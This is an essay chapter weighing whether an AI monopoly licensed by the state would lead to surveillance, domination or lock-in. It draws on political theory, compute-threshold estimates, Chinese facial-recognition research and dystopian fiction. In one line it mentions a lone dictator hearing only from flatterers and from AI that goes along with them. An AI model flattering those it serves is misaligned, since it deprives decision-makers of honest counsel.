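In the 1960s, the political scientist Juan Linz described an authoritarian state as one that limits political competition but has no elaborate ideology and mostly wants people to stay out of politics. His main example was Franco's Spain, where the Church and some businesses kept a degree of independence. A totalitarian state tries to direct every part of life and demands active support. Neither kind has to watch everyone. The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, never had many more than 30,000 staff for a population of roughly 80 million, and it got much of its information from people who denounced their neighbours.

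In a corporatist economy, the government bargains with a few official organisations that each represent a whole industry or its workers. Mussolini's Italy imposed such organisations by force. Austria built a democratic version after 1945, and businesses there must belong to an economic chamber. In a regulated monopoly, such as AT&T before 1984, one company supplies the market and the government supervises its prices and terms.

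In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a milder government, whose power over its citizens would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would keep them in permanent childhood by providing for their needs and managing their affairs. They could still vote, and would console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. Such a government might know a great deal about its people, but mainly in order to look after them.

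The arrangement is by definition only a regulated monopoly, though it could cover far more of the economy than AT&T did. The five premises don't settle whether the country holds free elections, has an official ideology or monitors its people. If citizens received a large dividend from the firm and gradually stopped making decisions for themselves, Tocqueville's description would fit best. A democracy could also become a surveillance state if voters repeatedly approved more monitoring out of fear of crime or dangerous AI.

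### The six marks of totalitarianism

In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features that totalitarian states share. They thought the features supported one another, so a state with only one or two of them would not count as totalitarian.

| Feature | Does the arrangement have it? |
|---|---|
| An official ideology that covers all of life | No, and it doesn't need one |
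| A single mass party, usually led by one person | No, and it doesn't need one |
| Police who rule by terror | Not by definition, but AI makes it easier |
| A near-monopoly of mass communication | Not by definition, but AI makes it easier |
| A near-monopoly of weapons | Most states already have this, and AI could tighten it |
| Central direction of the whole economy | Partly, by definition |

The last feature is the closest match. If AI did nearly all the work in the imaginary country, anyone who could give the firm orders could direct most of the economy, though they might choose not to. Soviet planners decided how many shoes each factory should make, but a bakery that rents its AI agents from the firm could still decide what bread to bake.

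Communication could be easy to control if most people got their news through the firm's agents. A change to one model would alter what millions of people heard, so a censor would no longer have to read every newspaper. A robot army would also tighten control of weapons.

The arrangement could work without an ideology or a mass party because it needs fewer people. Twentieth-century dictators had to motivate millions of workers, soldiers and informers, and used parties, rallies and youth movements to do so. AI agents don't need to be motivated this way. A ruler who relied on them could have more control than Stalin and still lack two of the six features. The list may therefore describe how people took total control in the 1930s better than it describes how they would do it with AI.

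### Watching chips or watching people

People who want to restrict AI disagree about how intrusive the enforcement would have to be. In one online exchange, a participant imagined controls at a few choke points in the hardware supply chain, perhaps with limits on how much hardware or data one person could own. On this view, the controls would be ordinary regulation and would not require an authoritarian government. One argument for this view is that governments already arrest people who try to build nuclear bombs, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the world a dystopia.

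The reply was that AI is easy to control only while so few companies can make the chips. Chips have many harmless uses, so a secret chip factory would be easier to hide than a bomb programme. People could also link many small computers over the internet and claim to be training something harmless. Inspectors who began with a few factories would have to move on to data centres, and eventually to people's homes.

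Another point in the exchange was that fewer people might try to evade the rules if the licensed AI gave them most of what they wanted, because they would have little reason to build another. This would work best if the AI were cheap and useful, and worst if the firm charged monopoly prices or refused to serve its critics.

Technical work on treaties supports the worry that enforcement would spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that each year developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability and can buy more compute per dollar. Inspectors therefore have to watch more and more hardware, or watch a large amount from the start.

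Surveillance can expand without anyone planning it, as it did in banking. In the early 1970s, the United States began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. That limit stayed the same for more than fifty years while inflation reduced the value of $10,000 by more than 80%, so the rule came to cover many transactions worth less in real terms than its designers had in mind. A fixed limit on training compute would instead cover too little as training grew more efficient. Officials would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring in smaller developers.

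### How small a forbidden training run could become

How quickly the limit would have to fall depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by placing 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's ability and F is the number of operations used to train it. The number k measures how much ability a developer gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated that k is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

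e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. After five years at this rate, an equally capable model would take

10^26 ÷ 6^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 operations

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, so one chip could do the work in roughly a year. The model might not fit in one chip's memory, but four chips could finish in about three months. Today, the same model would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. That would take a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

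If this is right, then anyone who wanted to stop people from building today's best models would, by 2031, have to keep track of individual chips. But the rate is very uncertain:

| Fall in compute needed each year | Operations needed after five years | H100 chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,800 |
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

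The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues give a much wider range, from no improvement to 50-fold a year. At the 50-fold rate, after five years one chip could do the job in about 13 minutes, which is hard to believe.

The gains may also be much smaller for small training runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, and assumed the rate was the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

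Most of the rest seems to have come from improvements that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in training methods has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. If so, a person with a few chips would find it much harder to catch up than the sixfold figure implies. However, the largest models in their experiments had only about 29 million parameters, and a run of 10^22 operations would usually produce a far larger one. The right rate for that run is probably between the two estimates.

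### What the licensing office wants to prevent

Even if someone could train today's best model at home in 2031, the government might not care, because that model would be no threat to the leading developer. The compute used for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued and efficiency grew sixfold a year, the leading developer's effective compute would grow 30-fold a year. After five years, it would be about 24 million times what it is today.

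It would not threaten the firm's sales much either. A newcomer that wanted to supply a tenth of the country's AI labour would need about a tenth of the country's compute, and it would have to advertise. The licensing office could find such a company the way regulators find unlicensed banks, without looking inside anyone's home. Enforcing premise 4, which is about entry to the market, would require close supervision of data centres and businesses but not of the whole population.

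Preventing dangerous uses is harder. If a model trained today could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable model could still do so in 2031 unless defences had improved. The office would have to stop people from building such a model even after better ones existed. A government that restricted AI for safety might therefore watch more people than one that only wanted to protect the firm's profits.

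Recent figures make this problem look more urgent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A licence that applied only above 10^26 operations would not have covered them.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, called this bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster of computers large enough to use them. backslashN fears that clusters too small to be on the inspectors' list may soon be large enough, or already are. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. Nesov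 guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the latest methods would cut this to about 10^26, which is still far beyond what a private individual could manage.

There is already pressure to lower the limit. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the lower limit might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a bill with this limit would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He puts the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks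 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks's remark, suggests that the gap is smaller for many of Anthropic's models.

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, lowering the limit tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress, so Sacks has a point about where repeated reductions would lead. But a run of 10^25 operations still takes about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days, so a government could lower the limit to that level and still inspect companies rather than households.

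Open-weight models could bring enforcement into homes much sooner, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to train it. If the government banned a model that thousands of people had already copied, it could tell websites to remove the file and cloud companies not to run it. It would have to search private computers to find the remaining copies.

### The ability to watch and the decision to do it

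A government that doesn't need to watch everyone might still do so because it has become cheap. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) compares AI with the Stasi, the East German secret police. Towards the end of the regime, the Stasi had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million people, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. Page points out that AI could assign one agent to every citizen. Doing this with human watchers would take the entire population. With AI agents, it would cost $9.6 billion a year for a country of that size, assuming each costs the same $50 a month to run as the bookkeeping agent.

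Page compares the result to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard at the centre could look into any cell at any time. A few guards could control many prisoners only because the prisoners didn't know when they were being watched and had to behave as if they always were. AI could remove that uncertainty by watching every cell all the time.

Cheap monitoring could also make existing laws harsher without any change to their text. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offence it used to overlook. Suppose a driver rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction once a day, and police catch one offence in 10,000. At $150 a fine, the driver pays about $5 a year on average. If cameras caught every offence, the driver would pay nearly $55,000 a year.

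Software has already been held to a traffic law more strictly than people are. In 2022, Tesla recalled an update to its self-driving system because it made cars roll through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues see a benefit in strict enforcement, since it might force legislators to repeal laws that make sense only when police ignore most violations. But a government that wanted to silence its critics might prefer to keep those laws, because if everyone breaks some rule every week, officials can always find a reason to punish a particular person.

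Monitoring everyone would produce many false alarms. Suppose one person in 10,000 is plotting against the government, and an AI system correctly classifies 99% of both plotters and innocent people. In a country of 16 million, it would identify 1,584 of the 1,600 plotters, but it would also accuse about 160,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of the accused would be guilty. A government that ruled by fear might tolerate that many errors, but one that respected the courts could not arrest people on this basis.

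People could also use AI to avoid being watched. Bullock and colleagues expect a contest in which the state uses AI to analyse financial records and messages, while individuals use it to disguise their transactions or create false identities. This contest would be uneven under the arrangement, because most people would have to hide from the state with agents rented from a firm the state controls.

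The arrangement would also give the government much of the information it needed for surveillance without any new cameras. Four-fifths of the country's agents would run on the firm's computers, so the firm would have a record of what people asked those agents to do. A single secret order could be enough to obtain these records. If a hundred companies held them, the government would have to give an order to every company, and some might go to court or tell their customers. Laws could make surveillance harder, for example by requiring the firm to delete its records or to encrypt them so that only customers could read them.

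The rulers might not want to watch everyone, since they could have little to fear from strikes or protests. They would have more reason to watch the engineers who could copy or alter the models, and the officials who might plot against their rule. They might watch perhaps tens of thousands of people very closely and leave everyone else largely alone. This would weaken the people best placed to resist, though it would not be a surveillance state.

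### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance can help a government keep control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, threats and political demands between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. It identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI, and about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from them.

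Beraja and colleagues first found that unrest led local authorities to buy more of this AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations over the next three months. Local authorities with growing economies might have had both more protests and more money for AI, so the researchers also looked at unrest they could predict from the weather. Storms can keep people at home, and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. The effect was larger by this method, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

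They then tested whether the AI reduced unrest by comparing how places with more and less AI responded to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Simply comparing levels of unrest would have been misleading, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Where the security agencies' stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the increase in unrest from this weather was about a quarter smaller. It was about half as large where the agencies also had more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no noticeable difference.

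AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have a clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply better governed. The main result is fairly imprecise, though, and is statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Some protests may also have moved elsewhere, or people may have expressed their anger in ways that news reports missed.

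The companies benefited too. A company had produced about ten more software products two years after its first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were also about three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, but they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its success in AI comes mainly from repression.

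In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and more so in years when they had domestic unrest. They found no similar pattern in AI imports from the United States.

This evidence predates modern AI agents, which can read messages and follow conversations as well as recognise faces, so it probably understates what a government could do now. It also shows that a government can build a large surveillance system without one dominant supplier. China's security agencies bought from more than a thousand companies.

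### The narrow corridor

Surveillance is only one way for a government to become too strong, and a government can also become too weak to protect anyone's freedom. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state that overpowers society and one that can't keep order, provide basic services or defend people's rights. They call these the despotic Leviathan and the absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Countries stay in the corridor only if the state and society both grow stronger and keep each other in check.

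Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give the state far better surveillance and replace officials who might have refused an order. Or it could spread to companies, criminals and private groups until the state could no longer govern them.

The balance of power can also shift toward the state without any new surveillance, if people lose the leverage their work gives them. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work made democracy more likely, because large groups of workers could organise easily and were hard to suppress.

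Restricting entry would help prevent the second danger, because fewer private groups would have powerful AI. But it would make the first danger more likely by leaving that AI with a company under the government's authority. A government that started out weak would not necessarily be safer for its citizens. If it came to depend on the company, as the council did in the story of Project Fortress, it might not be able to stop the company from watching people for its own purposes.

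## Is it a dystopia?

How much a country watches its people doesn't determine whether it is bearable to live in, so "dystopia" needs a separate standard. The literary scholar Lyman Tower Sargent defines a dystopia as an invented society that its author "intended a contemporaneous reader to view as considerably worse" than the reader's own. *Theses on Dystopia* starts from this definition and treats the word strictly as a noun for a kind of book, because the adjective invites moral judgement. But calling this concentration of power dystopian is a moral judgement, and an author's intention can't settle whether it is correct.

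The historian Gregory Claeys, in an essay reprinted from *Dystopia(n) Matters* (2013), describes several uses of the word "dystopia". Some people think pursuing utopia inherently leads to dystopia, while others think dystopias are utopias that went wrong. The word can also cover any dark vision of the future, such as rule by machines or environmental collapse. Claeys finds that in all these uses, someone imposes control from outside and people stop deciding things for themselves, so he sees dystopia as the opposite of democracy.

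That won't satisfy a reader who cares mainly about whether people are safe and healthy. Another reader might accept a bad decade if the next generation could put things right. These concerns lead to three standards:

- People live badly, meaning that many of them are poor, ill, frightened or in pain.
- People are unfree, even if they live well.
- The future is closed to correction, so nobody can undo a mistake once they recognise it.

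### Orwell and Huxley

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), food is scarce, the police torture dissidents, and the ruling Party intends to stay in power for ever. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), hardly anyone is hungry, lonely or afraid. The World State grows people in bottles, trains them from infancy to enjoy their assigned work, and gives them a pleasant drug called soma. Ten World Controllers make the important decisions. Judged by comfort alone, the World State is better than almost any real society, yet most readers would not want to live there.

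Huxley thought *Brave New World* was a better forecast than *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world* reprints the letter he sent Orwell in October 1949, in which he doubted that "the policy of the boot-on-the-face can go on indefinitely". He expected rulers to discover within a generation that training infants and hypnotising adults with drugs was more efficient than clubs and prisons. He was wrong about the hypnosis, but his reasoning about efficiency is still useful. Force was expensive because it needed so many guards and informers. AI could make both force and persuasion cheap, so efficiency no longer clearly favours Huxley's version over Orwell's, and rulers who needed nobody's work might use neither.

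The standards can come apart in other ways too:

| Society | Do people live badly? | Are they unfree? | Is the future closed to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the Party succeeds |
| *Brave New World* | No, by their own account | Yes | Almost entirely |
| A poor democracy during a drought | Yes | No | No |
| A rich democracy that has just adopted laws nobody can ever change | No | Not yet | Yes |

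Few people would call the poor democracy a dystopia, which suggests that hardship alone is not enough.

### Would people live badly?

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why life under extremely concentrated power might be tolerable, though it doesn't find them very convincing. One is that AI could make it cheap for rulers to be generous. In the earlier example where machines could fully replace workers, output rose 41-fold. The ruler of that economy could give everyone today's average income with about 2.4% of output (1 ÷ 41).

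Economists use the "dictator game" to study how much people share when there is no penalty for keeping everything. One player divides some money with a stranger, who can't refuse the split or retaliate. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of more than a hundred of these experiments found that players gave away about 28% on average, but over a third gave nothing. If rulers were like the average player, they would share far more than 2.4%. However, laboratory volunteers have not fought their way to power. They also give much less when the rules let them take money from the other player.

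Completely secure rulers would also have less reason to be cruel, although 80,000 Hours adds that spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

No historical case tests this directly, because no ruler has ever been that secure. Stalin had beaten every organised rival by 1937, and his police still shot about 680,000 people over the next two years. He may have been cruel because he still felt threatened. If so, he might have killed fewer people had he been truly secure, though it is hard to know what would have made him feel safe.

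The economist Mancur Olson gave a better-known reason to prefer secure rulers. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, since another bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and expects to stay takes only part of each harvest, and may pay for roads and guards so that the next harvest is larger. This restraint depends on the villagers growing the food, so if machines grew it instead, the bandit would lose nothing by neglecting the village.

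King Leopold II had to work with a parliament and a constitution in Belgium, but in the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, he answered to nobody who lived there. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villages to collect rubber. Historians think the population fell by millions, although nobody had taken a census. The difference in how he behaved in the two countries suggests that the constraints mattered more than his character. The comparison is imperfect because his racism also affected how he treated the Congolese, and because he wanted their labour, which a ruler with robots would not.

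A secure ruler can also do great harm by mistake. In 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised Mao's plan for rapid industrialisation and lost his post. Local officials had learned to exaggerate their harvests, so the state took grain that villages needed, and the resulting famine probably killed tens of millions. AI might help by estimating harvests from sensor data instead of officials' reports, but someone would still have to persuade the ruler to act on the figures.

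Much would therefore depend on who was in charge, and 80,000 Hours worries that people willing to seize power would tend to have other bad traits. It gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Reluctant or unusually competent people might also end up in charge, perhaps to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. But even they could break their promises without penalty once those became inconvenient.

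Suppose four out of five rulers are decent and the fifth is cruel. A country with a long series of rulers will have some terrible years and many tolerable ones, while a country with one permanent ruler has a 20% chance of always being terrible. Life under such concentrated power could be very comfortable, but people would be relying on luck more than citizens of a working democracy do.

### The kindly master

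Comfort doesn't make people free, according to philosophers known as republicans, after the Roman republic rather than the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains their view with the example of a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. Republicans consider him unfree because his master could start whipping him tomorrow. They reject the definition of freedom as the absence of interference, because it leads to the absurd conclusion that this slave is fairly free and becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood.

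Joseph Priestley made the same point about governments in 1769, when he wrote that if the people of England could make the American colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last penny. The tax was small, but the colonists could not stop England from raising it.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination more exactly. Someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving you about it or threatening to do any of these. They dominate you if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it. In Pettit's example, an employer who could fire you for speaking about politics but lets you speak still dominates you, because you speak only with their permission.

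Not all domination is equally serious. Pettit is most concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing your own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. You can still do that with a rich neighbour who could annoy you in trivial ways.

The bakery in the imaginary country is probably dominated in Pettit's sense. Suppose the baker wants to tell the licensing office that the dominant firm overcharges. The firm has never cut off a critic, but it could, and the bakery has no bookkeeper to fall back on. The baker therefore has a good reason to keep quiet, even if the firm's managers are kind. The firm could also interfere without the baker noticing, because the baker gets most business advice from the firm's agents and deception counts as interference. In Pettit's view, people can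 be dominated without ever finding out.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real wrong is subordination, or standing below another person. As Pettit reads him, people can be inferior to those who run a company but not to the company itself, and powerful people could end subordination by refusing to use or welcome their power. If Kolodny is right, a modest and considerate chief executive would remove much of the problem. Pettit replies that people would still depend on the executive's good nature, whereas a law would protect them whatever the executive was like.

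Domination can also occur without anyone intending it. Pettit points out that a new technology can make people's hard-earned skills worthless even if nobody meant it to. Those people still have a complaint against the state if it could help them and doesn't. Economic power could likewise become concentrated in one company and one government through ordinary business decisions that nobody meant as a grab for power.

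### When the ruler is a company

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to employers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* summarises her argument that most people in liberal societies spend their working lives under autocratic rule that they would never tolerate from a state. For Anderson, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. She calls it private if those in charge treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business. An employer can tell staff what to wear and say, and in much of the United States can fire them for what they post online outside work.

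An employer's harshest punishment is dismissal, which Anderson compares to exile. A dismissed worker can usually find another job, though often under another boss with similar powers. In an automated economy, a company might have few employees left to govern, but it could govern its customers in much the same way, by setting terms of use and withdrawing access from customers who broke them.

How bad this exile would be depends on the smaller suppliers, which provide 20% of AI labour in the imaginary country. If the firm expelled 1% of its customers, the smaller suppliers would need to expand by only 4% to serve them (0.8 ÷ 20). If it expelled half, they would have to triple in size. So if the licensing office let them grow and they were not afraid of the firm, a few small competitors could protect individual critics quite well, but not half the country.

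### The argument and two objections

The case for calling the arrangement a dystopia on grounds of freedom goes like this:

1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere at will with choices that matter for a decent life.
2. Under the arrangement, people need AI for many of those choices.
3. The leaders of the company or the government can withdraw or alter that AI at will.
4. People can't get equally useful AI elsewhere, or live well without it.
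5. So most people are unfree, however well their leaders treat them.
6. A society in which most people are unfree in this way is a dystopia.

One objection is that the first step condemns every society. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. All three are benevolent, but he still depends on them staying that way. Simpson argues that everyone is in this position, because other people could always join forces against them. A population strong enough to restrain its government is also strong enough to turn on any one citizen, so everyone is dominated by either the state or the people.

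Lovett and Pettit defended the theory against this charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. In his latest version of the reply, Pettit says that citizens can act together only where they have a ready plan, such as an election or a court case. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. The reply works well for voters but less well for mobs, which have often organised without any plan from a constitution.

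Some people are much less free than others, even if Simpson is right that nobody is perfectly free. Suppose each master has an independent 10% chance of turning cruel. A slave with one master faces a 10% risk, while a slave with three masters, at least two of whom must act together to hurt him, faces a 2.8% risk (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). With a hundred masters who could hurt him only by majority, the risk would almost vanish, unless cruelty spread from one to another. Someone who commanded the country's AI agents could act without persuading anyone else to join in, and so would be much closer to the single master.

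The other objection is that good law can bind even a monopoly, which would make the third step false. According to Pettit, citizens are free only if the state cannot keep them from leaving, single out individuals for worse treatment, or choose laws without regard to what citizens think. Courts and the rule of law can remove the power to single people out, and elections and protests can restrain the choice of laws. A country could similarly bind a company by making it serve everyone on published terms and letting customers appeal to a judge.

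Pettit's test for such a system is whether people who lose a decision have reason to think it was just "tough luck" and not the result of someone's ill will. A start-up could think this if it failed a published safety test, but not if the test was secret.

Republican philosophers disagree about what stops power from being arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think clear and reliable rules are enough, while others think the people affected must share control over it. On the first view, the firm's customers might be free if its rules were public and courts enforced them. On the second, they would also need a say in the rules. A country could follow perfectly fair procedures and still regulate life in such detail that few people would want to live there.

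### Three hard cases

George Pullman built a town for his railway-carriage workers outside Chicago in the 1880s. It had brick houses, running water, parks and a library, and his company owned all of it. The company could evict tenants with ten days' notice. The economist Richard Ely stayed there in 1884 and called the town "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism" in an article the next year. When a depression came in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents, and the workers went on strike the next year. In 1898, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses.

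Pullman's tenants lived better than many other workers in the 1880s, but they were already unfree, as the wage cut later showed. Even so, few people would call the town a dystopia. Tenants could move to a neighbouring district, and a court outside the company's control could break up its property. Neither would be possible in a company town that covered the whole world.

Singapore is the usual example of a well-run state with one dominant party. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and Singaporeans are among the richest and longest-lived people in the world. Other parties compete in elections and win some seats, but the government has often sued its critics for defamation and can detain people without trial. It imprisoned Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition legislator, this way for more than 22 years.

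Singaporeans therefore have less protection from their government than Pettit would want. But the government does respond to them. After the ruling party's share of the vote fell in 2011 to about 60%, its lowest since independence, the government built more public housing and tightened immigration rules. Singaporeans can also emigrate. A reader who thinks Singapore is no dystopia may be giving it credit for this responsiveness and the freedom to leave as much as for its wealth.

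A licensed monopoly in a democracy is the mildest case, but its customers' protections can depend on who owns it and what its licence says. In electricity supply, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting them off. Four years earlier, it had ruled that the Constitution gave no such protection to a customer of a private utility in Pennsylvania, even though the state had licensed the company and regulated it heavily. Regulators can write the same protection into a private company's licence, but they have to think to include it.

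If the dominant AI company worked under a licence like that, with independent courts and real elections, most people would call it a badly concentrated industry, not a dystopia. However, the courts and voters might come to depend on the company's AI for their information, as in the story of Project Fortress. Judges couldn't protect a customer singled out by a model if they had no way to tell that it had happened.

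### A future nobody can correct

Lock-in is a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. Dictatorships have so far been reversible because dictators die, their officers betray them, crowds keep protesting, or other countries intervene. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could prevent most of these things from ending a dictatorship. Machines would not join a strike or an uprising. A government run by AI could keep following a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and if one country dominated the world, no foreign power could threaten it.

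Spain shows how much the death of a ruler can change. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977 with the new king's support. An AI successor that Franco had trained to be loyal might have upheld the regime's principles instead.

Small changes in a regime's chance of ending make a large difference to how long it lasts. If a dictatorship has a 3% chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of being gone after about 23 years. If AI cut that to 0.1%, the figure would be about 690 years:

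0.999^n = 0.5, so n ≈ 693

These percentages are only illustrations, but they show that a regime doesn't have to be invincible to outlast everyone who remembers anything else.

Lock-in would be dangerous even under well-meaning rulers, because they can be wrong about morality. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent. Educated Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a Roman emperor with obedient machines could have preserved it indefinitely while trying to rule well.

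Making something permanent isn't always bad. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and this preserves Germans' ability to correct mistakes. A permanent official religion, or a permanent licence for one company, would take away some of that ability.

### How many people should hold power

The number of people in charge also affects how likely they are to find and act on good values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate the best number with some simple models. One assumes that most powerful people would be content with a pleasant life in our own galaxy and would care little about the rest of space. A few, whom it calls bodhisattvas, would want to use those distant resources in the morally best way. Others, called rivals, would want them for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves.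 The fraction of the possible value that people achieve is

B ÷ (B + R)

where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. If there are none of either, hardly any of the value is achieved.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With N people in power, the expected fraction is then

½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^N]

| People in power | Expected fraction of the possible value |
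|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

A group of ten rulers will almost certainly include no bodhisattva. Beyond about 100,000 rulers, adding people adds rivals as well as bodhisattvas, and the average stops rising.

Forethought considers other benefits of more people sharing power. People with different aims might agree to pay for something they all value a little. If each person values a shared good one-thousandth as much as a private one, at least 1,000 people must contribute for the deal to be worthwhile. Powerful people also think better when equals argue with them, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers and AI that goes along with them. Most of this improvement in thinking comes from going from one ruler to between ten and a hundred.

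Forethought's models suggest that the best number of people to hold power is between 10,000 and one million, though their author thinks the true figure is higher because the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power. The models also assume that powerful people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The staff of one company or one presidential administration are much more alike, so a hundred of them might be little more varied than a handful of strangers. The models' inputs are mostly guesses, including the assumption that there is a single correct morality.

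This means that the number of companies matters less than the number of people with real influence over the dominant one. By this measure, a monopoly answerable to a large and varied electorate could do better than three companies run by like-minded friends. However, the models show little difference between having a million people in power and having eight billion, so the case for giving everyone a vote has to rest on fairness and freedom.

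### Nowhere else to go

Being able to leave protects people who stay as well as people who go, because a government that can lose its people has a reason to treat them better, at least while it needs them. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more East Germans left that way, protests grew at home, and the Wall opened within two months.

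Pettit thinks a constitution can protect citizens' right to leave a state, but he notes that other states may refuse to admit them. Under the arrangement, people who left might also find the same company and the same rules wherever they went. If one government were more powerful than all the others, it could ask them to send critics back. With two rival blocs, people could leave one for the other if it would admit them.

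Emigration would also put less pressure on a government that no longer needed workers. East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it was losing doctors and engineers. A government with AI doctors might be glad to see its critics leave. The critics would escape, but their leaving would do little to help the people who stayed.

### The dangers of many holders

Concentrated power has to be compared with a realistic alternative, which could also be dangerous. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety, that great-power war would end if one country held all the power, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous technology. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, the survivors might think a monopoly would have been preferable.

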